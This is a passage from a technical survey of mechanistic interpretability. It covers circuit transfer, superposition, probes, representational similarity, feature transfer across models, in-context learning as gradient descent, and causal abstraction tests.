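One-way transfer, the most common result, doesn't establish that two variants use different algorithms, because the circuit for the harder variant may contain everything the easier one needs, plus something extra. In Llama, for example, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for two, but the circuit for two numbers failed on three. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are better evidence of different mechanisms, and four of them come from indirect object identification. The copying task was the exception, as all nine of its pairs transferred in both directions, which agrees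 with the results of Bayat Makou and colleagues.

Overlap predicted these outcomes poorly. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way, and 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions. Even 0.45 is higher than the 0.37 overlap between frequency bands in the largest Pythia model, where the differences hardly mattered. The two studies used different models and search methods, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but it is still hard to see what threshold could separate shared computations from different ones.

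Two circuits can do the same computation without overlapping, because a model with redundant connections can carry out the same steps through different ones. Overlap also doesn't guarantee the same computation, because a component can carry different information on different inputs. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a study by Franco and colleagues in which the same name-mover head received quite different signals depending on the prompt's wording, though its general role stayed the same.

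### What a transfer test can establish

Testing a circuit on inputs other than those used to find it measures directly whether its connections are enough for the new inputs. If one circuit works on the other's inputs but the other fails on its inputs, the first may include most of what the second needs. An overlap score is the same in both directions and can't show either of these things.

Success is harder to interpret, because a circuit that works on both tasks may contain two separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues showed this in Llama by extracting a circuit from a mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. They scored circuits on a scale where 0 matches a model with every component disrupted and 1 matches the full model. The mixed circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. But a circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and one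 found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit worked on both tasks because it combined parts of these two circuits. Researchers therefore need to extract a circuit for each condition separately and test each on the other condition.

Researchers also need to limit the test to the connections they selected. Many studies keep every connection that leaves a selected head, including those the search deleted. When Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with the connections common to all five conditions, accuracy in the largest model rose by 85 percentage points. They include the study by Tigges and colleagues among those that compare circuits at the level of heads. This criticism applies more to claims about which components the Pythia circuits contain than to the claim about a shared algorithm, which rests on path patching between groups of heads.

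Transfer tests of this kind work only within one model, or between copies with the same layout, because a connection in GPT-2 has no counterpart in the same position in Pythia. They still inform comparisons between models by showing how widely the original finding applies. In GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues found their circuit, none of the seven pairs of variants transferred in both directions. Wang and colleagues used 15 sentence templates, and Tigges and colleagues generated their 70 prompts with the same software. The evidence for a shared algorithm therefore covers prompts of that form, and a model might handle prompts with three people or a passive sentence differently.

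## Transfer of a representational format

The circuit in GPT-2 small passes the location of the first "John" from one group of heads to another. This description does not specify how the model encodes the location. A second model might pass the same information between the same kinds of head in a different form.

A format is a mapping from the values of a quantity to points in activation space. For a digit d, the two encodings in the list-reading networks were

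size: d → d · v

switches: d → v_d

In the first, v is a single vector, so the digits lie evenly spaced along a line. In the second, each digit has its own vector, and all the digits are equally far apart. Researchers have also reported circles for weekdays and helices for numbers.

Two models can arrange their representations in the same shape, but they usually don't use the same vectors. No direction in the residual stream is special, because rotating every residual vector and adjusting the weights to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Digits can therefore lie on a line in both models even if the two lines point in unrelated directions. Inside an MLP layer, however, the nonlinear function acts on each entry separately, so individual entries, called neurons, can have meanings of their own.

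### Five features in two dimensions

The best-known finding about format in small networks is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "mentions a dog". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in a network that compresses a list of numbers and then reconstructs it:

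h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The list x holds the feature values, and h has fewer dimensions than x. Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, weighted by each feature's importance.

How the network stores five features in two dimensions depends on their sparsity. If the features are almost never zero, it stores the two most important ones at right angles and doesn't store the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stores four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five as a pentagon.

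Simple arithmetic shows why a pentagon can work. Call the features A to E in order around the pentagon, and give every direction a length of 1. These are the values of Wᵀh, before the bias and the ReLU, when the active features equal 1:

| Active features | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| A and B | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

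The bias of −0.31 removes the small positive values, and the ReLU turns the negative ones into zero. When only A is active, its output is 0.69, which is too low, but the other four outputs are correctly zero. When A and B are both active, all five outputs are exactly right, but when A and C are both active, the output contains only B, which is absent from the input. At 90% sparsity, though, only about 8% of inputs have two or more active features.

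Without the ReLU, overlap never pays. Elhage and colleagues show that the loss then behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i and Wᵢ is its direction. The first sum is the cost of leaving features out, and the second is the cost of interference between features that overlap. The ReLU makes negative overlaps free whenever only one feature is active, and sparsity makes that the usual case.

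### Count, geometry and cause

The claim that a large language model uses superposition may mean only that the model represents more features than it has dimensions, each as a direction. It could also include the toy model's geometry of pairs and pentagons, or its explanation that overlap causes little interference when features are sparse. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to generalise but were much less certain that the geometry would.

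Later work on toy models supports their caution about geometry. According to *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), pairs and polygons occur in networks with only a few dimensions and a few active features. The trained networks it studies either represent every feature or, if they are narrow, represent some equally important features and neglect others. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a different loss function can produce one large block of overlapping features where the original model forms small polygons, and that correlated features can produce clusters and cycles. Language models have thousands of dimensions, many correlated features and a different loss function from the original model, so there is little reason to expect pentagons in them.

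Sparsity only partly explains why features share neurons. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a simple function to each of 100 sparse features. Under squared error, the network applied the function to half the features and ignored the others. When the loss penalised large errors more heavily, the network shared its neurons among all the features. The inputs were sparse in both cases, so the loss determined whether features shared neurons.

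### Superposition in large language models

The original evidence for superposition in large models was that many of their neurons respond to several unrelated things. Superposition would produce such neurons, but other causes could too. For example, if two features each align with their own neuron, rotating both directions by 45° makes each neuron respond to both features, but the features still don't interfere because their directions remain at right angles. Shi and colleagues also cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which such neurons formed even though the network had enough dimensions to give each feature its own.

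Researchers therefore look for directions instead of neurons, usually with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that they train on a model's saved activations:

z = ReLU(W_in h + b)

h ≈ Dz

The list z is several times longer than the activation vector h, and training penalises large entries in z, so only a few are active at once. Each column of D is a candidate feature direction. Barez and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders have recovered millions of features from language models. Many respond to a single concept more cleanly than neurons do, and manipulating some of them changes the model's behaviour.

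The count of millions of features in a space of a few thousand dimensions is not conclusive, because it depends partly on the length of z, which the researcher chooses in advance. An autoencoder can also split one feature of the model into several. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Barez and colleagues add that these methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition, and conclude that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis.

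However, *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) assumes that production models have strongly overlapping features, citing *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025). The 2025 paper notes that a language model must represent more than 50,000 tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions. Randomly oriented directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so if overlap drives the loss, doubling a model's width should halve the loss due to overlap. Across open language models, the loss fell as width to the power −0.91, close to the predicted −1.

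The unembedding table has a direction for every token, and there are more tokens than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. But Shi and colleagues point out that the analysis treats tokens as the features and doesn't measure the intermediate layers, where the more abstract features would be. A matching exponent also doesn't identify the cause of the scaling. Their definition of superposition further requires that a single decoder can recover the overlapping features accurately, which counting directions can't establish.

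The count is still plausible for the middle layers. Elhage and colleagues observe that language models contain information about people whose names probably make up less than a millionth of the training text, and a great many facts must be that rare. The case is weaker for mixture-of-experts models. Elhage and colleagues predicted that these would have less superposition because they can have more neurons for the same amount of computation, but Shi and colleagues found no direct test of that prediction.

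### What a probe establishes

Researchers use a sparse autoencoder to look for directions in a model's activations without specifying in advance what those directions should represent. With a probe, they choose a quantity and train the probe to predict it from the activations. High accuracy means that the activations contain information about the quantity in a form that this kind of probe can decode. Several controls are necessary before high accuracy is evidence about the format the model itself uses.

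The probe may itself have learned the task. To detect this, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019, in which the experimenter gives every word an arbitrary label, so that "dog" might always be a 3 and "run" always a 7. The model can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. A probe with 95% accuracy on parts of speech and 90% on the control task is much weaker evidence about the model than one with 95% and 50%.

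The information may also be readable from an untrained network. Shi and colleagues cite a proof by Hänni and colleagues that, when inputs consist of sparse yes-or-no features, a linear readout from a suitable random layer can recover whether any given pair of features is present together. If a model encodes "in French" and "is a question", a successful probe for "is a question in French" may therefore not reflect any learning. Running the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights shows how much of the score does not depend on training.

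Low scores can mislead too. Shi and colleagues give an example with two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, stored in one dimension as h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder with a ReLU reads positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second, and fails only when both are active. The share of each feature's variance that it explains is

R² = 1 − p/(1 − p)

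which is about 0.95 if p is 0.05. The best linear probe explains exactly half, however sparse the features are. An experimenter who tried only linear probes might wrongly conclude that the network stores these features poorly.

Even a well-controlled probe can't show that the model uses the information the probe decodes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists this as a basic limitation, since probes detect correlations, not causal variables. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels. A successful probe reaches only the second level, which means that a stated kind of decoder can recover the feature's value. The fifth level requires changing the feature and seeing behaviour change through the expected pathway.

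### Comparing whole representations

Probes test one quantity at a time. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares everything two networks represent at a given layer. The experimenter runs both networks on the same inputs, puts the activations in matrices X and Y with one row per input, and subtracts each column's average. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. An equivalent procedure is to make a table for each network of the dot products between every pair of inputs, and to take the cosine between the two tables. The score is 1 if the networks find the same inputs similar to the same degree, up to an overall scale. Rotating either network's activations makes no difference, and the networks can have different widths.

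Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, applied CKA to language models from eight families. They used 16 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness, and compared activations at the last token of each problem. The main results are averages over the 91 pairs among the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The two largest models were used only in a check on problem difficulty.

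Usama and Chang divided each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Similarity averaged 0.875 before this layer and 0.274 after it. They conclude that the models encode problems similarly but reason about them differently, so findings about input processing should transfer better than findings about reasoning.

The first of those numbers is less impressive next to the reported baseline. Networks with random weights had an average similarity of 0.864, while the trained models scored 0.612 in the same comparison, so by this measure training made the models less alike. Transformers with random weights still share an architecture and receive the same texts, which is evidently enough for a high score.

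Usama and Chang report that average similarity drops to 0.274 after the decision point, which is hard to reconcile with the similarity of 0.917 they report for deep layers in a separate analysis by depth. The size of the drop may depend heavily on how they divided the layers.

Similarity was higher on problems that fewer models solved, at 0.897 on those that at most four of the 14 models solved and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. Adding the two largest models barely changed the gap. In mathematics the pattern reversed, with similarity of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike, but they acknowledge that they proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

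Superposition also makes CKA scores harder to interpret. Shi and colleagues describe an analysis showing that networks with identical features can score lower than networks that share only some. Suppose that network P stores independent features A and B in opposite directions and C at right angles to them. Network Q stores A and C in opposite directions and B at right angles to them. Network R stores A and B as P does but lacks C. If the features have equal variance, CKA is 0.6 between P and Q, which have the same features, and 0.89 between P and R, which don't. A low score in late layers could therefore come from a different arrangement of the same features.

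### A signal that is present but hardly used

Usama and Chang also tested whether models share a signal of correctness. They trained a linear probe to predict from one model's activations whether that model would answer correctly, then applied the probe to another model. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 55% with shuffled labels. A better baseline is always guessing the more common outcome, which would be right 62.9% of the time, about three percentage points less than the probe.

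They then removed the directions the probe relied on. This changed only 1.5% of the models' answers on the five problems that all 14 models had solved, and 5.5% on the 224 problems that at least ten had solved.

Usama and Chang interpret this as shared information that models encode but barely use. The data fit that interpretation, but a probe that performs so close to the baseline may have found very little. It might also have detected how hard a problem looks, which would help predict success without being a step towards any particular answer. The intervention supports the narrower conclusion that whatever this probe detects has little effect on the output.

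### Carrying features from one model to another

A more direct test of a shared format is to take a feature direction from one model and use it in another. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tried this on models that differ only in random seed. The models were a 104,000-parameter transformer that tracks nested brackets and nine versions of Pythia with 70 million parameters. For each architecture, McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one model's activations and used it to reconstruct another's.

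He measured success by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for guessing the average activation every time. In most layers of the Pythia models the score was negative, so the transferred autoencoder did worse than guessing the average. McCann then used a batch of activations from both models to find the rotation R that best maps one set onto the other:

A₂R ≈ A₁

After this single rotation, the same autoencoder scored between 0.85 and 0.99. The rotations looked random: their average distance from no rotation was 31.99, and the expected value for a random rotation in 512 dimensions is √(2 · 512) = 32. The directions also shift during training. In one Pythia model, an autoencoder from step 3,000 failed on the finished model, scoring −0.86, but scored 0.73 after a rotation.

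Good reconstruction is only limited evidence of shared features. In the bracket networks, McCann's autoencoder also reconstructed random noise, with a score of 0.94 to 0.98, when the noise had the same average and the same correlations between dimensions as the real activations. The rotation may therefore have aligned the broad statistics of two models without aligning their individual features. A stricter test checks whether each feature is active on the same tokens in both models. In Pythia, rotation raised the average correlation from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer, which is still far from a one-to-one match.

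The study also shows how a measure of matching features can mislead. Researchers often train a separate autoencoder on each model and count how many feature directions in one have a close match in the other. By this measure, about 98% of features matched between seeds, even without a rotation. McCann's explanation is that the directions align but the part of the autoencoder that reads the activations does not. But a random rotation should have moved the directions too. The two autoencoders may have started from similar random values and stayed near them, which would fit the result of Korznikov and colleagues.

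Steering vectors had similar results. A steering vector is the difference between a model's average activations on two kinds of text, such as positive and negative sentences, and adding it to the residual stream should push the output towards one kind. McCann took vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers from one Pythia model and added them, without rotation, to the others. The vectors changed the other models' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the original model's. This is a failure of transfer, since a vector that points in an arbitrary direction can disrupt a model without having its intended meaning. Among bracket networks that shared fixed output weights, a vector for nesting depth did transfer unchanged, with almost exactly the original effect, because the shared weights had fixed which direction represented depth.

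A rotation works only between models of equal width. Going from a small model to a large one requires a more general linear map, which can stretch and flatten as well as rotate. Usama and Chang cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used linear maps to transfer behaviour between language models. They also cite stitching experiments, which join the early layers of one model to the later layers of another and tend to fail when the join is late.

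How much a successful transfer shows depends on the kind of map used. A rotation preserves every distance and angle, so if a rotated feature works in the second model, the two models share the geometry as well as the information. A general linear map can turn ten on/off features into positions on a line, so a successful transfer shows only that the second model's format can be derived from the first's. Such a map from 512 dimensions to 4,096 also has over 2 million adjustable parameters, so it needs testing on new inputs and against a random network. If a mapped steering vector then produces the intended change in behaviour, the second model evidently uses that direction, though perhaps in a different algorithm.

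### Testing a claim about format

Suppose a researcher claims that a large model encodes digits as sizes along a line, as some small network does. The line has to match the activations better than the alternatives do, preferably for values left out of the fit, because a flexible enough curve passes through any ten points. The researcher could fit the line to the activations for 0 to 8 and predict where 9 should be. The switch format gives no basis for such a prediction, since each digit has an unrelated direction.

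The researcher should then repeat the analysis on the same architecture with random weights. The line might already appear in the untrained network because of how the tokenizer or the prompts present digits, in which case the large model didn't learn it.

The last requirement is an intervention whose result depends on the format. Replacing the whole activation for 3 with the one for 8 would probably make the model answer as if the digit were 8 whatever the format, so this test can't distinguish a line from switches. In a better experiment, the researcher moves the activation for 3 five steps along the fitted line, changes nothing else, and checks whether the model answers as if the digit were 8. As a control, the researcher also moves the activation the same distance in other directions. If only movement along the line produces the predicted answers, the model is using the digit in the form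 the researcher described.

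## What it takes to show a shared algorithm

Moving a digit's representation along a fitted line tests how a model encodes one quantity. To show that a large model runs a small model's algorithm, researchers must also show that it computes the same intermediate quantities and uses them in the same way. They have tried to do this by comparing outputs, swapping intermediate quantities during a run, and reading the computation from the weights. Reading the weights gives the strongest evidence and comparing outputs the weakest, but outputs are by far the easiest to collect from a large model.

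### A gradient step inside an attention layer

The claim that in-context learning is gradient descent rests largely on matching outputs. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, repeatedly measures the error on some examples and changes the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error fastest. A language model's weights don't change while it reads a prompt, so the claim is that its activations produce the same predictions that a much simpler model would make after a few training steps on the examples in the prompt.

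von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed how an attention layer could do this. Suppose the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asks for the y that goes with x = 3. The simple model is y = wx, with w starting at 0. One step of gradient descent on the squared error is

w ← w − (η/N) Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ

where N is the number of examples and η is the learning rate. If η is 0.3, the new w is 0.15 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1.5, and the prediction for x = 3 is 4.5. The correct answer is 6, and a second step would bring the prediction to 5.625.

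An attention head without softmax can compute 4.5 in one pass. It uses each xᵢ as a key, each yᵢ as a value and the new x as the query. The attention scores are 3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6, and the weighted sum of the values is 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30. Scaling this by 0.15 gives 4.5. The head produces the prediction that follows the training step without storing the new w, so a claim that it runs gradient descent has to be about the predictions after each step.

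The construction shows only that suitable weights exist. To see what training produces, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of this kind on random linear problems, each with ten examples and ten input numbers per example. On 10,000 new problems, its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step with a well-chosen learning rate. The two also matched on inputs larger than any in training, where both got worse in the same way. The second result is more informative, because many methods could agree on problems like those in training.

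Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues matched them with a variant, GD++, that also transforms the inputs at every step:

x ← (I − γXXᵀ)x

Here X contains all the example inputs and γ is an adjustable number. For a five-layer network, the fit was almost perfect, but it required tuning ten additional numbers. A procedure with that many adjustable numbers can match more networks than plain gradient descent, so the match is weaker evidence for any particular algorithm.

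### From regression to language models

These networks were trained only on regression problems. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, extended the claim to GPT models pretrained on ordinary text. They showed that attention can be rewritten to resemble gradient descent, and reported that giving a model examples in its prompt has similar effects to fine-tuning it on them. This claim is much stronger because the model supposedly being trained is the language model itself, not a small linear model inside it.

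*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on models with 1.3 billion parameters. One of the original measures is the cosine between the change that the prompt's examples make to each attention layer's output and the change that fine-tuning makes. The original version rescaled the outputs before subtracting them to get these changes. Deutch and colleagues show that, with this rescaling, two random, unrelated changes can score 0.25. Without it, the measured changes scored an average of 0.10 over six datasets.

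In the same comparison, untrained models scored at least as high as trained ones on four of five datasets. An untrained model can't learn from its prompt, so a score it can match is not evidence of a learned algorithm. On a second measure, which compares changes in attention, the trained models scored higher on three of the five datasets, so there may still be some resemblance.

Deutch and colleagues also raise a theoretical objection. When a model reads a prompt, each layer can depend only on earlier layers. In fine-tuning, the change to a layer also depends on later layers, because the error signal passes back through them. When Deutch and colleagues altered gradient descent so that each layer learned without this signal, the cosine rose to 0.17, which is still low. The objection applies to Dai and colleagues' claim but hardly affects the original construction, in which the trained model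 is a single linear layer.

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), Shen, Mishra and Khashabi distinguished the claim that a transformer can have weights that implement gradient descent from the claim that ordinary pretraining produces such weights. They tested the second claim on LLaMA-7B by comparing its predictions when the prompt contained examples with its predictions after fine-tuning on the same examples. The ten most probable next tokens differed much more between these two conditions than between two prompts with the same examples in different orders.

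Gradient descent on a batch averages over all the examples, so their order doesn't affect the result, but it considerably affected LLaMA-7B's predictions. Variants of gradient descent that process examples one at a time do depend on order, though Shen and colleagues found that they depended on it much less than the model did.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that prompting is equivalent to fine-tuning the whole model, but weaker evidence against the idea that the model runs a small regression somewhere inside it. Shen and colleagues tried fine-tuning only the value matrices of a single layer, but they could not search every part of the model. They also fine-tuned for 200 passes over the examples, whereas the construction allows only one step per attention layer.

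More recent work has not shown a shared algorithm. In *The Alchemy of Thought*, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026) compared three language models with two simple classifiers on six text-classification datasets. The classifiers were logistic regression, which learns by a method like gradient descent, and nearest neighbours, which predicts the most common label among the most similar examples. The language models agreed slightly more with nearest neighbours. But the prompts contained those same similar examples, so nearest neighbours simply predicted the most common label in the prompt, and a model could agree with that for many reasons. On one news dataset with ten examples, all five methods were 88% or 89% accurate, which leaves little room for them to disagree.

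Even for regression, the experimental evidence that training produces gradient descent is still unclear, according to *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026).

### Different procedures with the same answers

Part of the difficulty is that several algorithms solve linear regression. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, compared the predictions available after each layer with the successive steps of two algorithms. Gradient descent multiplies the remaining error by a roughly constant factor at each step, while an iterative form of Newton's method squares it. If half the error remains and the constant factor is also one half, the next three steps go as follows:

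| Method | Now | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 6.25% |
| Newton's method | 50% | 25% | 6.25% | 0.4% |

Both would eventually give the same answer. The transformers improved at the rate of Newton's method, with each middle layer making about as much progress as three steps. This is better evidence than a match in the final output, because it compares intermediate predictions. The result may also be partly compatible with GD++, which, like Newton's method, corrects for the curvature of the error. Both accounts describe repeatedly improving an estimate while correcting for curvature, but they differ in the finer details.

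Inputs designed to make algorithms fail can also help distinguish between them. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, altered examples in the prompt to force a particular wrong answer. In the problem above, an attacker who wants the one-step method to predict 9 can change the second pair from (2, 4) to (2, 9), because 0.15 × 3 × (2 + 18) = 9. The same change makes ordinary least squares, which finds the best-fitting line exactly, predict 12. If two networks run the same algorithm, an attack designed for one should work on the other.

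Attacks on the linear transformer, which performs a gradient step, failed on transformers with the standard GPT-2 architecture. Attacks also transferred poorly between those transformers and least squares, and even between large transformers that differed only in their random starting weights. Anwar and colleagues suggest that identical training may therefore produce different algorithms. The networks may instead approximate one algorithm on normal prompts and deviate from it in different ways on strange ones. In either case, a description based on normal prompts would be wrong about the strange ones.

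The algorithm a model learns can also depend on its training data. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a transformer learns to take one gradient step when its data meet a particular condition, but that in general it will not perform plain gradient descent. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) identifies a gradient-based mechanism that spans several layers, but again in models trained on synthetic sequences.

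A network can match an algorithm's accuracy even when it seems too shallow to run that algorithm. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) reports a trained two-layer transformer with an average squared error of 0.000058, comparable to that of four well-tuned steps of gradient descent. Two layers seem too few for four steps, since the known construction needs three layers for two steps.

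A match can also come from algebra. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that the examples in a prompt have the same effect on an MLP layer as a change to that layer's weights. Suppose the vector that enters the MLP is (1, 0) without the examples and (1, 2) with them, and one neuron has weights (3, 1). The examples raise the neuron's input from 3 to 5. Without the examples, changing the weights to (5, 1) would also give 5.

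Adding examples one by one gives a series of such weight changes, which looks like training. But Dherin and colleagues point out that any series of additive changes can be written as gradient descent on some loss. The result holds even for a network with random weights, and the network never carries out the equivalent computation. It is a true statement about inputs and outputs that leaves open which steps the network takes. (With suitably chosen weights in a linear attention layer, the same formula does reduce to an ordinary gradient step on the regression problem.)

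### Swapping an intermediate sum

An intervention can test whether a network follows the steps of an algorithm. The theory behind such tests is causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops in general form. A researcher writes the algorithm as a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones, and proposes which part of the network's activations corresponds to each variable. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding activations in the network.

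The usual change is an interchange intervention. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first computes a + b and then adds c. The experimenter takes a base input, 2 + 3 + 4, and a source input, 6 + 1 + 9, and does the following:

1. Run the network on the source and save the activations that supposedly hold a + b, which is 7.
2. Run the network on the base, where a + b is 5, and replace the corresponding activations with the saved ones.
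3. Compare the network's answer with that of the algorithm after the same swap, which is 7 + 4 = 11.

Neither input has 11 as its ordinary answer. Other answers would suggest other contents:

| What the swapped activations hold | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| a + b | 7 + 4 = 11 |
| a | 6 + 3 + 4 = 13 |
| b | 2 + 1 + 4 = 7 |
| b + c | 2 + 10 = 12 |
| the final answer | 16 |
| nothing the network uses | 9 |

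The experimenter repeats this for many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of pairs on which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, calls the algorithm's answer the counterfactual label.

The score depends on the choice of pairs. If the source were 1 + 4 + 9, a + b would be 5 in both inputs and the predicted answer would still be 9, so a network unaffected by the swap would pass. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the theory does not specify which interventions to evaluate, so researchers have to choose pairs on which rival hypotheses predict different answers.

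### Learning which directions to swap

A network may spread a + b over many neurons that also carry other information. Replacing whole neurons would then change too much or too little. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, learns which directions to swap. It rotates the activation vector h with a matrix Q, swaps the first k entries and rotates back:

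z = Qh

z′ = first k entries of z from the source, the rest from the base

h′ = Qᵀz′

Gradient descent adjusts only Q, with the network's weights fixed, so that running the network on from h′ gives the answer the algorithm predicts. If this works for a small k, the k directions behave like the hypothesised variable. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) repeats the procedure with different values of k and evaluates the best alignment on interventions not used in the fitting. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) avoids the repeated searches by learning k as well, and applies the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model. Researchers have also used DAS to study arithmetic in language models.

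A perfect score doesn't establish that the network has combined its inputs into the proposed variable. Suppose the swapped directions hold a and b separately. Swapping both turns 2 + 3 + 4 into 6 + 1 + 4, which gives 11, the same result as swapping a stored sum a + b. The original DAS experiments included a case like this, in a network that decided whether one word entails another. DAS found a perfect alignment with a variable for that relation, but the representation could be broken down further into parts that identified the individual words. In another task, which tested whether two things were equal, no such breakdown was possible. The test therefore also has to include looking for smaller parts that can be swapped on their own.

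### When too many algorithms pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether tests like these identify a single explanation. They trained very small networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough that they could enumerate every candidate explanation.

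XOR has more than one natural algorithm. A network could check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or it could check for "first without second" and "second without first" and return true if either holds. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms on the XOR network, and each reached perfect interchange intervention accuracy in several places. Starting from circuits didn't single out one algorithm either, because many different sub-networks reproduced the outputs perfectly and a single sub-network often had several consistent interpretations.

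Finding one algorithm in several parts of a network matters little for transfer, because the claim that a large model runs an algorithm doesn't depend on where it runs it. It is more serious to find two algorithms in one network, since either could then "transfer". XOR has only four possible inputs, though, and so only 16 ordered pairs of base and source inputs, while a wrong algorithm would have to pass far more tests on a task with thousands of inputs. But a large network also has far more places to look for a match, so the result for tiny networks doesn't show how often two algorithms would be found in one language model.

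Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raise a more general objection in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. The definition of causal abstraction allows the map between activations and variables to be any reversible function, not just a rotation. They prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm that gives the same outputs if the map can be arbitrarily complex. The main assumption is that different inputs produce different activations.

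The addition example shows why. If every input has its own activation vector, a complex enough map can identify the input 2 + 3 + 4 from its vector and compute that a + b is 5. When the experimenter changes the 5 to 7, the map can return a vector that makes the network answer 11. The network then passes the test because the map did the addition.

Sutter and colleagues confirmed that this happens in practice. With a nonlinear map, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy for an indirect-object algorithm in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. They also aligned the algorithm with the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do it either. But as training progressed, simpler maps became sufficient. The map's complexity may therefore provide information that accuracy alone doesn't, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to weigh it against accuracy.

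### Making the test harder to pass

The most direct reply is to allow only rotations or other linear maps, to which the proof doesn't apply. This assumes that the network encodes the variable in a linear subspace. The assumption still allows for a circular encoding, because a circle lies in a plane that a rotation can isolate. But a linear map would miss a variable encoded in a more complicated way, so a failed test wouldn't show that the variable is absent.

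Linear maps also have a weakness, because they can add. Suppose a layer holds the three inputs as sizes along separate directions, before the network has added anything. DAS can rotate these directions so that one measures a + b and another measures a − b. Swapping only the a + b direction in the example makes the sum 7 and leaves the difference at −1, so the activations now represent the inputs 3, 4 and 4. The network answers 11, as predicted, whatever order it adds them in. DAS would find a perfect alignment with an intermediate sum that the network hasn't computed.

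Testing rival variables in the same layer exposes this. A layer that still holds the raw inputs would pass for a + b, b + c and a + c. A layer that has replaced a and b with their sum would pass for a + b but fail for b + c, because b is no longer available separately. A paper that claims a particular order of steps should therefore report scores for the wrong orders as well as the right one. Another useful control is to run the same search on the model with random weights, as Sutter and colleagues did.

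A swap can also put the network into a state that it never enters on its own. With 2 + 4 as the base and 7 as the new sum, the activations in the example would stand for 2.5 and 4.5, although the network has seen only whole numbers. If the network then behaves as predicted, it may be using a pathway that plays no part in its normal computation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) deals with this problem.

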